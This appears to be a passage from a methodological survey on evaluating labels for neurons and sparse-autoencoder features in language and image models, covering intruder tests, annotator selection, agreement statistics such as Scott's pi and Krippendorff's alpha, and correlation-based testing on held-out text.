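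On 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, people picked the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Their accuracy was lower for weaker activations but still well above chance, which suggests that many features keep some of their meaning at activation levels that the usual top-activating texts don't cover.

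Two people's scores for a smaller set of 40 features had a correlation of 0.87, which may be suspiciously high. Each person answered only three to five questions per feature, so chance should have lowered the correlation if they had seen different texts. They probably answered the same questions, in which case the correlation partly reflects agreement about which questions were easy, whatever made them easy.

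A variation on the test can show whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. All five texts activate the feature, but one does so more strongly or more weakly than the rest. Paulo and Belrose gave this task to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. With four of the strongest texts and one of the weakest, it found the odd one 51% of the time. With one strong text among four weak ones, it did so only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. The strongest texts seem to share something that the weakest lack, so a label based on the strongest would not describe the weakest. The weak texts apparently have too little in common for a strong one to stand out, and the strong one may even look like the best example of whatever pattern there is.

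Sun and colleagues ran an odd-one-out test with 42 participants recruited on Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each question showed four examples, so guessing would be right 25% of the time, and three people answered each one. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 90% across seven datasets for the new classifier's concepts, and from 35% to 85% for three earlier methods.

The new method scored highest on every dataset, but sometimes only narrowly. Each score is based on about 60 answers, three for each of 20 concepts, so the gap between 86.7% and 85% on the Twitter dataset is a single answer. The researchers had also used a language model's feedback to train these concepts to be understandable, so the result shows what is possible rather than what a typical feature is like.

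### How many correct answers are enough?

An average over many units can be precise even if each unit gets only a few questions. A verdict on a single unit needs more. With five options, a person who guesses on ten questions will get two right on average, and the chance of getting k or more right is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ (10 choose j) · 0.2ʲ · 0.8¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to 10

This gives p = 0.033 for five correct answers and p = 0.006 for six. The table shows how often a unit would pass each threshold, depending on how often people can really spot its intruders.

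| Long-run share of intruders that people find | At least 5 of 10 correct | At least 6 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (guessing) | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 37% | 17% |
| 65% | 91% | 75% |
| 80% | 99% | 97% |

If 56 features were all meaningless, about two would reach five correct answers by luck. Requiring six lowers the chance that at least one passes to about 30%, but it also fails a quarter of the features that people can solve 65% of the time. Features in the 40% row will mostly fail at either threshold, so a failed test is not good evidence that a feature has no pattern.

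Fewer questions leave very little room for wrong answers. In the Prolific study, a single concept got three answers, and guessing would get two or more right 16% of the time. Only a perfect score (p = 0.016) is much evidence about one concept. All these figures assume that the answers are independent, so each question should use fresh texts, and several people's answers to the same question should not count as separate evidence, for the same reason as in a lineup test.

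The reading is manageable because ten questions with five texts each add up to 50 short texts per unit, a quarter of the number in a full lineup.

### What a correct choice leaves open

In Paulo and Belrose's study, the annotators were the authors. They knew what kinds of patterns features tend to have, so an outsider might score lower than their 65%. The Prolific results suggest that outsiders can do this kind of task, but they don't show how outsiders would have done on these features.

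The highlighting is a bigger worry. Annotators saw markers around the tokens that activated the feature in the four activating texts, but around random tokens in the intruder. Suppose a feature responds to an assortment of nouns with no theme that anyone could describe. Four texts would have a noun highlighted, and the fifth might have a comma or half a word. A reader could pick the fifth because its highlighting looks arbitrary, without finding any theme in the other four.

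Some of this is legitimate, since "nouns" is a pattern of a sort, but there is no way to tell how much of the 65% it accounts for. Highlighting nothing would solve the problem, but it would make features that respond to a single word much harder to recognise. Each intruder activates some other feature, so researchers could instead highlight the token that activates that feature. The highlights in all five texts would then mark tokens that activate a real feature.

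Beating chance in an odd-one-out test also doesn't show that features are better than arbitrary directions. Paulo and Belrose compared people's scores with 20%, the score expected from guessing, and a higher score shows that the texts belong together. But Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for random directions in BERT as often as for neurons, and people would probably do well on those groups of similar sentences too, as they would on the texts for the "trainers" feature from an untrained network. A better comparison would give people the same test on random directions and check whether they do worse.

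The main weakness of the odd-one-out question is that a correct choice does not show why the reader made it. Suppose the sentence "The museum bought three paintings in Paris" is added to four of the invented sentences, those about the phone, the committee, the suitcase and the bridge. A reader who thinks the pattern is delay will pick the museum sentence, and so will a reader who has noticed the words "before", "after" and "until". The group passes the test, but the result does not rule out either label.

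Across the 56 features, people's odd-one-out scores had a correlation of 0.69 with scores from a test in which a language model uses a written label to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the feature. The correlation was only 0.50 when the model judged whole texts without highlighting. Some of the disagreement between the measures is noise from the small number of questions, but evidently a feature's texts can clearly belong together even when its label predicts its activations badly.

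A better-chosen intruder can show which pattern a reader has found. If the fifth sentence is "The train is late again", a reader who has spotted the three words will pick it, but a reader who is thinking of delay has no reason to. To choose such an intruder, the researcher must already suspect both labels, and must check that the train sentence leaves the unit inactive.

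## Choosing annotators and reading their agreement

Paulo and Belrose answered their own odd-one-out questions, Geva and colleagues recruited graduate students, and other researchers hire strangers online. The choice of annotators affects which patterns they can recognise and how readily they report one. Many studies have two or more people read each group and publish how often they agreed. Annotators can agree on a wrong label, so high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. They can also seem to disagree when they have noticed the same thing.

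### Authors, students, experts and crowdworkers

| Annotators | What they know | What they may expect | What they cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | What units in language models tend to respond to | The result their paper predicts | Their own time, so they read few groups |
| Trained students | Some linguistics or machine learning | Whatever their supervisor seems to hope for | Wages or course credit, plus training |
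| Domain experts | The subject of the texts, such as law or programming | Distinctions that matter in their own field | High hourly rates |
| Crowdworkers | Everyday topics | That every task has an answer | Cents per label |

Authors are more likely than outsiders to notice that a unit responds to grammar or punctuation. But an author who hopes that a new method finds meaningful features may accept a doubtful pattern without realizing it. Expertise doesn't prevent this, since the graduate students who had taken a course on a personality questionnaire reported more false associations than the undergraduates.

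Hiding which groups are controls keeps this hope from biasing the annotation towards the real groups, but it does not prevent bias in decisions that researchers make later. After their blind annotation, Bolukbasi and colleagues decided by hand which of a neuron's labels to merge, while testing a hypothesis that predicts several meanings per neuron. Someone who did not know the hypothesis might have merged more of them. Nobody can tell how much this mattered, because no outsider annotated the same groups.

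Crowdworkers are the only practical choice for labelling thousands of units by hand. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk described about 20,000 units of image models, with three people per unit. They earned $0.08 per label, or about $9.60 an hour, so the 60,000 labels cost roughly $4,800 in pay. Reading text takes longer than looking at pictures, so each label costs more. At $12 an hour, the rate in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a two-minute label costs $0.40.

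Experts cost far more. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues checked by hand how 41 papers described their annotators. The work cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 for each of the 72 annotation tasks in those papers.

How much expertise annotators need depends on the corpus. Most people can recognise song titles, but few would recognise comments in assembly language. An annotator without the right background will miss such a pattern or, worse, report a more obvious one instead.

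Researchers usually screen crowdworkers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* accepted only native English speakers with some college education and an approval rating of at least 95%, and gave them four test questions on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. Such questions catch people who aren't paying attention, but a test also needs a few random groups, for which "no pattern" is the right answer, to catch people who see patterns everywhere.

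### Crowdworkers who ask a language model

A worker can now paste ten sentences into a chatbot and submit its answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have overlooked some. Nine respondents admitted that AI had filled in parts of the survey itself. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. In a 2025 study, 34% of participants on Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions.

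The main danger for labelling studies is false agreement. Two workers who give the same sentences to the same chatbot will probably submit similar labels, and the researcher will count this as independent agreement. About a third of the 44 researchers had become suspicious because different workers' answers were so alike.

The most common warning signs were a style typical of AI and unusually fast answers, each mentioned by 64% of the 44. Completion time is the more useful check for labels like "song titles", which are too short to have a style. Some researchers warn workers against using language models or disable copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that such measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

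Crowdworkers can do poorly even with these precautions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers each coded 20 texts from an earlier study, with copying and pasting disabled and several checks for bots. They consistently agreed with other human coders less than language models did. Workers who had secretly used a model should have matched the coders about as well as the models did, so the low agreement suggests that most of the crowdworkers did their own work, but with less care or training than the other coders.

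### What researchers report about their annotators

Readers can allow for these problems only if they know who the annotators were. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 computational linguistics papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers usually reported where they had found their annotators (90% of tasks) and the annotators' expertise (87%). They reported any training for only 19% of tasks and published usable guidelines for only 34%.

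The papers named no agreement statistic for about 60% of tasks, though some of these tasks had only one annotator. Reporting was worse when people judged a model's output than when they built a dataset. These figures may make reporting look better than it is, because the search favoured papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract.

Crowdsourcing fell from 47% of tasks in 2018–2021 to 25% in 2022–2025, while the share that used authors as annotators rose from 7% to 11%. The model's labels for recruitment matched the human consensus on only 59% of the tasks checked. Such errors probably don't explain the large fall in crowdsourcing, unless they changed a great deal between the two periods. The rise in author annotation is less certain.

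An interpretability study should also report whether the two annotators knew the hypothesis, and how often they both said yes, both said no, or disagreed. Bolukbasi and colleagues published these three counts, which are enough to calculate chance-corrected agreement.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who each say "yes" nine times out of ten will usually agree, even if they never read the texts. *Chance-corrected agreement* measures how far they do better than that:

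agreement = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of groups on which they agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Three common statistics differ mainly in how they define chance:

- **Scott's pi** assumes that both annotators say yes at the same rate. If q is the share of all their answers that are yes, then Pₑ = q² + (1 − q)².
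- **Cohen's kappa** gives each annotator a separate rate, so Pₑ = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).
- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It allows any number of annotators and missing answers, and can count a gap of three points on a scale as worse than a gap of one.

Pi suits the BERT study, because six people took turns as annotators and the published counts do not show who gave which answer. For the 25 neuron groups, both annotators said yes to 20, both said no to 3, and they split on 2. They therefore agreed on 23 of 25 groups (Pₒ = 0.92), and 42 of their 50 answers were yes (q = 0.84). This gives

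Pₑ = 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

pi = (0.92 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.70

| Groups | Answers that were yes | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 84% | 92% | 73% | 0.70 |
| Random directions | 91% | 82% | 83% | −0.10 |
| Random sentences | 33% | 62% | 56% | 0.14 |

Krippendorff's alpha, which makes a small correction for sample size, is 0.71, −0.08 and 0.15.

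The value for random directions is negative, despite a raw agreement of 82%, because almost every answer was yes. Only 6 of the 66 answers were no, and each came from a different group. If two people each say no 9% of the time at random, they will both say no to fewer than one group in a hundred, so it is unsurprising that they never did so in 33 groups. The annotators agreed that nearly all the groups had a pattern, and we can learn almost nothing from the few exceptions about whether they can tell good groups from bad. If the other annotator had also said no to just one of the six split groups, pi would have been 0.20.

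Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the same effect in their own annotation. Two people recorded whether each paper gave its annotators' nationality. They agreed 89% of the time, but alpha was −0.05 because so few papers gave it. If everyone gives the same answer every time, alpha is undefined because its formula becomes 0/0.

Chance-corrected agreement therefore depends on the mix of groups as well as on the annotators. Over all 87 groups in the BERT study, pi is 0.48, far from the value for any of the three kinds of group. A study that mixes clear patterns with random groups will tend to get higher agreement than one that gives the same people only difficult cases.

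### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two annotators both report a pattern whenever at least three of ten texts mention money. They will agree about every group, so pi will be 1, even if every pattern they report is a coincidence. Annotators may also agree because they share an association or a habit, as the untrained judges of handwriting did.

Low agreement can even be a good sign in control groups. In the BERT study, pi was only 0.14 for the random groups, so most false alarms seem to have come from one annotator rather than both, though 29 groups are too few to be sure. Counting a pattern only when both annotators reported one lowered the false-alarm rate from 33% to 14%, but lowered the share of neuron groups with a pattern only from 84% to 80%.

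Adding a second annotator lowered the rate much less for the random directions, from 91% to 82%, probably because the sentences in those groups really resembled one another. A third or fourth annotator would not have revealed that the directions were arbitrary.

### When different words mean the same thing

In the BERT figures, two annotators agree if both found *a* pattern, even if one wrote "weather" and the other "verbs". Comparing the labels themselves is harder. For one corpus, Bolukbasi and colleagues list "military conflict", "war history", "military moves" and "military maneuvers" as separate patterns, even after removing duplicates. Exact matching would find no agreement among these four labels.

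*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* measured agreement between its three crowdworkers with BERTScore, which pairs each word in one label with the most similar word in the other. Identical labels score 1. The averages for seven image models were between 0.17 and 0.27, but the labels often agree better than these low scores suggest. For example, three people described one unit as "objects that are in pairs", "the edge of two round things next to each other" and "two of the same object next to each other".

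Other differences between labels reflect real disagreement about what a unit detects. For another unit, the three labels were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may fit the pictures, but a garden hose should activate a unit that detects long, thin shapes and not one that detects snakes. BERTScore cannot reliably separate this kind of disagreement from a difference in wording.

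The agreement score also seems to be higher for labels with typical phrasing. On four of the image models, labels from the study's automatic method scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the human labels, compared with only 0.17 to 0.27 for the human labels against one another. The automatic method was trained on thousands of human labels, so it may just have learned how people usually word them.

A more informative approach is to ask a judge who has not seen the groups whether two labels mean the same thing, with some pairs of labels from different units mixed in. If the judge accepts 70% of the pairs from the same unit and 10% of the mismatched pairs, the annotators largely agree. If the judge accepts 50% of the mismatched pairs instead of 10%, many of the labels are probably too vague.

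Another option is to have people apply both labels to new texts and calculate kappa from their answers. This would distinguish "delay" from "contains *before*, *after* or *until*", even though both fit most of the invented sentences.

### Two studies with very different agreement

Of two studies from 2026, one found almost perfect agreement between annotators and the other found almost none. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers who had worked with sparse autoencoders judged descriptions of 40 features. Each description explained how the texts that activate a feature relate to the words the feature makes the model more likely to produce. The researchers worked separately, without seeing the automatic scores, and rated each description's plausibility from 1 to 5. If a rating of 4 or more counts as a pass, they agreed on 37 of the 40 features (kappa 0.83). They agreed less often (70%,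 kappa 0.58) on whether the input and output had the same meaning, related meanings or no clear connection.

The study deliberately included descriptions with low, middle and high automatic scores, which helped because it gave the annotators both good and bad ones to tell apart. If both annotators had passed the same 37 features and disagreed on the other three, their raw agreement would still have been 92.5%, but pi would have been −0.04.

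In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that answers questions about the parts of two image models. For each model, nine people scored the answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.02 for one model and −0.01 for the other. Yet 78% and 76% of pairs of scores were within one point of each other, which the paper describes as strong practical agreement.

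Chance alone would produce about the same level of agreement. If evaluators ignored the answers and gave scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 at random, with probabilities of 35%, 40%, 18%, 5% and 2%, their average score would be 4.01, the same as the real average for the first model. Two such evaluators would give the same score 32% of the time and be within one point of each other 76% of the time. The real evaluators gave the same score 32% of the time for each model.

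Experts scored more strictly than beginners, by 0.41 points for the first model and 0.65 for the second. Chouman and colleagues attribute the low alpha to this difference and argue that the evaluators still agreed on what was better or worse.

The differences between the average scores of beginners, intermediates and experts are too small to explain most of the disagreement. For the first model, 46% of pairs of scores differed by one point and 22% by two or more, so the average squared difference was at least 0.46 × 1² + 0.22 × 2² ≈ 1.3. If the three groups were equal in size, the differences between their averages would contribute only about 0.07 to this, or 6%. For the second model, the share would be about 12%.

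The paper cites Kendall's W as evidence that evaluators agreed on the order. W runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), and it was 0.26 for the first model and 0.08 for the second. Nine people ranking at random would average 1/9, or 0.11, so the second figure shows no more agreement than chance. These rankings also compare the seven qualities with one another, for example whether answers were more coherent than useful, so they do not show whether evaluators preferred the same answers. A direct test would be to subtract each evaluator's average score from their ratings and recalculate alpha.

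A simpler explanation is that the answers were about equally good. If every answer deserves a 4, evaluators have no differences in quality to agree about, and alpha will be near zero however careful they are. Adding some deliberately wrong answers would test this. If the evaluators scored those answers much lower, alpha would rise. Otherwise, the average of 4 out of 5 would be very weak evidence that the original answers were good.

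The two studies also differ in what people judged, how clearly the researchers defined the scale, and how much the items varied in quality, so they do not show that specialists are more reliable than a mixed group.

### Setting up the annotation

A pilot round reveals unclear instructions before they affect the main data. Kunilovskaya and colleagues began with trial annotations and long group discussions, which they used to revise their categories. In a study of text groups, annotators might discover that they disagree about whether "all the sentences are short" counts as a pattern. But discussion can lead annotators to make the same mistakes, so researchers should check the false-alarm rate on new controls afterwards.

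Each annotator's false-alarm rate should be measured separately, because reports from annotators with different rates should not count equally. Suppose half of the groups contain a real pattern, and two annotators each find 90% of these. If the first annotator also reports a pattern in 10% of the groups without one, 90% of that annotator's reports are correct. If the second does so in 60% of those groups, only 60% of the second annotator's reports are correct.

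Estimating each annotator's false-alarm rate takes more random groups than most studies include. The six annotators in the BERT study read an average of about ten each. Three false alarms in ten would be compatible with a true rate of 7–65%. Ten in 30 would narrow the range to 17–53%, which is enough to identify someone who sees a pattern almost everywhere.

Annotators should write their labels and mark the texts that fit before they talk to one another, because once one person has suggested a label such as "delay", the others will find delays in the texts. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had at least two people annotate each paper independently, then compared the answers, discussed the differences and brought in a third person when they could not settle a disagreement. They calculated agreement from the answers people gave before the discussion.

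Discussion is still useful afterwards, because annotators can point to the texts that support their labels and withdraw any pattern that isn't there. If two labels fit the group, the researchers should keep both and test them on new text, since a vote would only show which one comes to mind more easily.

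## Testing a label on text the annotator has not seen

Researchers can't use the texts that annotators read to decide between two labels such as "delay" and "contains *before*, *after* or *until*", because the annotators chose both labels to fit those texts. A fair test requires *held-out text*, meaning text that played no part in forming the label.

### Dogs or animals?

Suppose a unit's three top-activating texts are about a spaniel, a terrier and a guide dog. One annotator labels the unit "dogs", another labels it "animals", and both labels fit all three texts. The table gives eight invented held-out sentences and the activations of two units on each. Either unit could have had those three top texts.

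| Held-out sentence | "Dogs" fits | "Animals" fits | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The puppy slept in the laundry basket. | yes | yes | 7 | 7 |
| A greyhound won by two lengths. | yes | yes | 6 | 6 |
| Two goats blocked the lane. | no | yes | 1 | 5 |
| The heron stood still in the shallows. | no | yes | 0 | 4 |
| Their cat ignored the visitors. | no | yes | 0 | 4 |
| The council raised parking fees. | no | no | 0 | 0 |
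| He plays the cello badly. | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Rain is likely on Thursday. | no | no | 0 | 0 |

Unit A detects dogs. Unit B detects animals, though dogs activate it most. If we score each text 1 when a label fits it and 0 when it doesn't, unit A's activations have a correlation of 0.99 with "dogs" and 0.49 with "animals". For unit B, the correlations are 0.70 and 0.94.

Only the texts about the goats, the heron and the cat distinguish unit A from unit B. They fall in the middle of unit B's activation range and at the bottom of unit A's, so a test has to include texts from the whole range, down to zero. It should also use more than one corpus, because the label "song titles" for neuron 221 might well have passed a test that used only other Quora questions.

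### Scoring both sides of the fit

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all published tests of labels have the same form. Each test uses a formula to compare two lists of numbers. The first list contains the unit's activation on each input. The second records whether the label fits each input, either as 1 or 0 or as the share of raters who thought it did. Studies differ in the formula, the inputs, who or what supplies the second list, and whether they score whole texts or single tokens.

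As with the pets neuron, asking people whether a label fits the top-activating inputs measures recall (the share of activating inputs that fit the label) but not precision (the share of fitting inputs that activate the unit).

The researchers collected 18 formulas and ran two sanity checks on each, using units for which they had a good label. In the *missing labels test*, they deleted half of the label's matches at random, which makes it too narrow. In the *extra labels test*, they added false matches at random until the label had twice as many matches, which makes it too broad. A useful formula should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often each formula's score fell for real units in image and language models.

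| Formula | Score fell when the label was too narrow | Score fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy (share of inputs where label and unit agree) | 24% | 70% |
| Correlation, on top-activating and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99% | 99.9% |
| Overlap (inputs that fit *and* activate, divided by inputs that do either) | 94% | 99.8% |

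To pass, a formula needed a success rate above 90% in both tests, on real and simulated units. The five that passed were correlation, overlap, cosine similarity (a relative of correlation), the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a label because most units are rarely active. If a unit activates on 100 of 100,000 texts, a label that matches all of those 100 texts and no others has an accuracy of 100%, and one that also matches 100 other texts still has 99.9%. But the overlap between the texts the label matches and the texts that activate the unit drops from 1 to 0.5.

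The fourth row of the table matters most in practice, because testing a label on some top-activating texts and some random ones seems like a sensible compromise. An invented example shows the problem. A corpus has 100,000 texts, of which 100 activate a unit strongly and 900 weakly. Annotators read 20 texts from each level and mark those that fit the label:

| Activation | Texts in the corpus | Fit the label, out of 20 read | Estimated number that fit |
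|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 19 | 95 |
| Weak | 900 | 8 | 360 |
| None | 99,000 | 1 | 4,950 |

Of the 28 fitting texts that the annotators found, 27 activate the unit, for an apparent precision of 96%. But the single fitting text in the bottom row represents almost 5,000 others. In the whole corpus, only 455 of about 5,400 fitting texts activate the unit, or 8%. Researchers can read as many top-activating texts as they like if they weight each activation level by its size in the corpus. The estimate will still be unreliable if it depends on one text, so they should read many more from the bottom level.

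As in Wason's experiment, tests that use only new text written to fit a label can't show that the label is too narrow.

The two sanity checks are a minimum requirement. Real labels don't go wrong at random, but Oikarinen and colleagues got almost identical results when they replaced the random extra matches with a real broader category. They also measured how reliably each formula scored right labels above wrong ones for units whose function they already knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0, correlation averaged 0.88, recall 0.67, and correlation on top-activating and random inputs 0.66.

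### Measuring correlation with crowdworkers

The correlation between a unit's activations and a label is

ρ = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μ_a)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. A computer can produce the activations cheaply, but people have to supply the second list. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, worked out how to do this at a reasonable price. They used pictures, but the method would also work for text.

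One study tested labels for neurons in two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw 15 pictures at a time, with an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle". Each judgment cost $0.004, so having three people judge every picture in the test set would have cost about $600 per label.

A small random sample takes less work to annotate but is nearly useless for a label that rarely applies. If a label fits one picture in 1,000, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of including none that fit. The researchers therefore used *importance sampling*, which picks informative inputs more often but gives them less weight. A picture that is 50 times as likely to be picked as in a random sample counts for 1/50 as much, so the estimate is the same on average as with random sampling.

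The most informative pictures are those that contribute most to the sum in the formula, mainly pictures that activate the neuron strongly and fit the label. The researchers estimated in advance which pictures would fit using SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. This reduced the number of judgments needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 30. Picking pictures by activation alone saved fewer judgments but was still much better than random sampling, and it needs no second model.

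Workers also made mistakes. For five neurons with clear labels, such as "lizard", nine people judged each picture, and 13% of their answers disagreed with the dataset's own labels. These workers were in the United States, had completed over 10,000 tasks and had approval ratings above 98%. Some of the disagreements may come from incomplete dataset labels, since a picture can show more than its official label. But vaguer neuron labels would probably produce more errors.

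To combine several answers about the same picture, the researchers used Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability that the label fits before anyone has answered, and η the error rate. After y people have said yes and n have said no, the probability is

P(fits) = π(1 − η)^y η^n / [π(1 − η)^y η^n + (1 − π)η^y (1 − η)^n]

They tried two starting values for π, 0.01 for every picture and SigLIP's estimate for each picture. With SigLIP's estimates, they needed about a fifth as many judgments as with other ways of combining answers. With 0.01, the formula did little better than a majority vote, so most of the reduction came from SigLIP rather than a better use of people's answers.

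Together, the two savings cut the main study's cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720, a factor of about 150. The study tested 1,000 labels produced by five methods for 100 neurons in each model, using 90 pictures per label and two people per picture. The researchers expected the correlations to be off by about 12% of their true value, or 16% without SigLIP's predictions in the pooling.

| Method | How it chooses a label | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
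|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Finds the concept that best predicts activation over the whole range | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations to concepts using a model of pictures and text | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has language models describe the top-activating pictures | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | Has a language model examine the neuron with tools, including new pictures | 0.12 | 0.09 |
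| INVERT | Finds the category that best separates high from low activation | 0.13 | 0.08 |

These are the average correlations with π = 0.01. Using SigLIP's guesses instead raises most of them, and Linear Explanations still comes first for both models.

This version of Linear Explanations also used concept scores from SigLIP to choose its labels, so pooling with SigLIP's estimates could favour that method. The results with π = 0.01 are a fairer comparison, and in those Linear Explanations beats the runner-up by 0.02 to 0.03, not much more than the standard error of each average (0.01 to 0.02). Two of the researchers had developed the two methods with the best overall averages, but the workers saw only labels and pictures.

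The researchers think Linear Explanations won because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activation. Methods that focus on the top pictures tend to produce labels that are too specific. Even the winning labels, with a correlation of 0.18, account for only about 3% of the variation in activation. Workers' mistakes lower this figure, and many neurons probably need more than one concept to describe them.

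### When a "yes" is usually wrong

When a concept is rare, most of the yes answers from a rater with a 13% error rate are wrong. Suppose a label fits 1% of texts. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 fit, and the rater correctly says yes to 87 of them. The rater also wrongly says yes to 13% of the other 9,900, which is 1,287 texts. Only 87 of the 1,374 yes answers are right, or about 6%.

Adding raters helps quickly if their errors are independent. The odds that the label fits start at 1 to 99. Each rater's yes multiplies those odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each no divides them by the same amount.

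| Answers | Probability that the label fits |
|---|---|
| One yes | 6% |
| Two yes | 31% |
| Three yes | 75% |
| Four yes | 95% |
| Two yes, one no | 6% |

In the last row, a two-to-one majority vote would count the text as fitting the label, although the text is 94% likely not to fit.

These figures assume that raters wrongly say yes as often as they wrongly say no. The crowdsourcing study reports one error rate for both, but people scanning for beetles may well miss a beetle more often than they report one that isn't there. If raters wrongly said yes only 2% of the time, a single yes would be right 31% of the time rather than 6%. A study of text should therefore measure the two rates separately.

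The assumption that errors are independent is more worrying. For the label "delay", a sentence like "The committee will vote in March" might mislead many readers in the same way. Suppose that 3% of the texts that don't fit a label mislead everybody, while the remaining errors are independent and each person's overall error rate stays at 13%. When three annotators all answered yes, they would be right only 18% of the time, compared with 75% if all errors were independent. When most of a very large panel answered yes, they would be right only 25% of the time.

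Researchers can check for shared errors by including texts that definitely don't fit the label. If two raters each wrongly say yes to 13% of these texts, and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on the same text about 1.7% of the time. A much higher rate means extra raters add less information than the formula assumes.

### Choosing between two similar texts

People can use a label to predict which of two texts activates the unit, instead of judging whether the label fits a text. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three annotators a label and two texts for each of 50 features. One text activated the feature strongly, and the other was similar in meaning but did not activate it at all. The annotators did not know which method had produced the label.

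| Source of the labels | Average correct choices out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 |
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.0 |
| Activation Oracles, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |

SAEExplainer is a language model that the researchers trained to write labels, rewarding it when texts based on a label activated the feature. Its lead of three features over Claude's labels could easily be chance, since the test covered only 50 features. The low score of Neuronpedia's default labels matters more, because researchers often rely on them. If annotators guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they could tell the answer from those labels for only about 12 of the 50 features.

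Because the texts in each pair are similar, this test is much harder than checking whether a label fits the top texts. Someone with the label "animals" for unit A would have to guess between a sentence about a puppy and one about a goat. But every pair contrasts a strong activation with none, so the test doesn't show whether a label fits weak activations.

For some features, even a perfect description of the top texts would fail on new text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and had it write ten more like them. They gave the model no label, so a bad label could not affect the result. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored as easy to interpret on an automatic measure, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 responded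 to at most a fifth.

Some of the new texts may have failed to activate a feature because they were poor imitations of the examples that did. To check, annotators compared 62 of these failures with the examples. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the 24 activating texts hidden among them. They rated another 16 texts, all written for other features, "weakly related" or "unrelated".

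So people could hardly tell texts that failed to activate a feature from real activating texts. Either these features fail to activate on texts where they should, as Tian and colleagues conclude, or they respond to something that readers don't notice. In both cases, a researcher who used a feature to find what its label describes would miss much of it. The study may understate the problem because it left out rare features and features that need more context than a short extract provides.

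### How much the score depends on the sample

A label's score also depends on which texts happen to be in the test. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a score can be from its true value. For accuracy, with n test inputs and m candidate labels, the error for every label is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

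√( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 texts and one label, this gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If a researcher picks the best of 1,000 labels using the same texts, the margin grows to 7.3 points. The value of m is unknown for the texts an annotator read while thinking of a label, but on held-out text it is the number of labels under test.

When estimating precision, only texts that fit the label count towards the sample size, n. If a label fits one text in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 texts will contain about ten that fit, and the worst-case margin of error is 43 points. The only practical way to get enough fitting texts is to search for them, or to sample likely ones more often and reweight the results to correct for this.

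van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores vary in practice. Language models both wrote and tested the labels in this study, but the choice of texts matters for people too. The researchers changed one thing at a time and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. In the table, "detection" means telling activating texts from others with the help of the label, and "simulation" means predicting the strength of the activation. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

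| What changed | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The ten example texts, drawn from the top 100 | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 |
| The corpus | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 |
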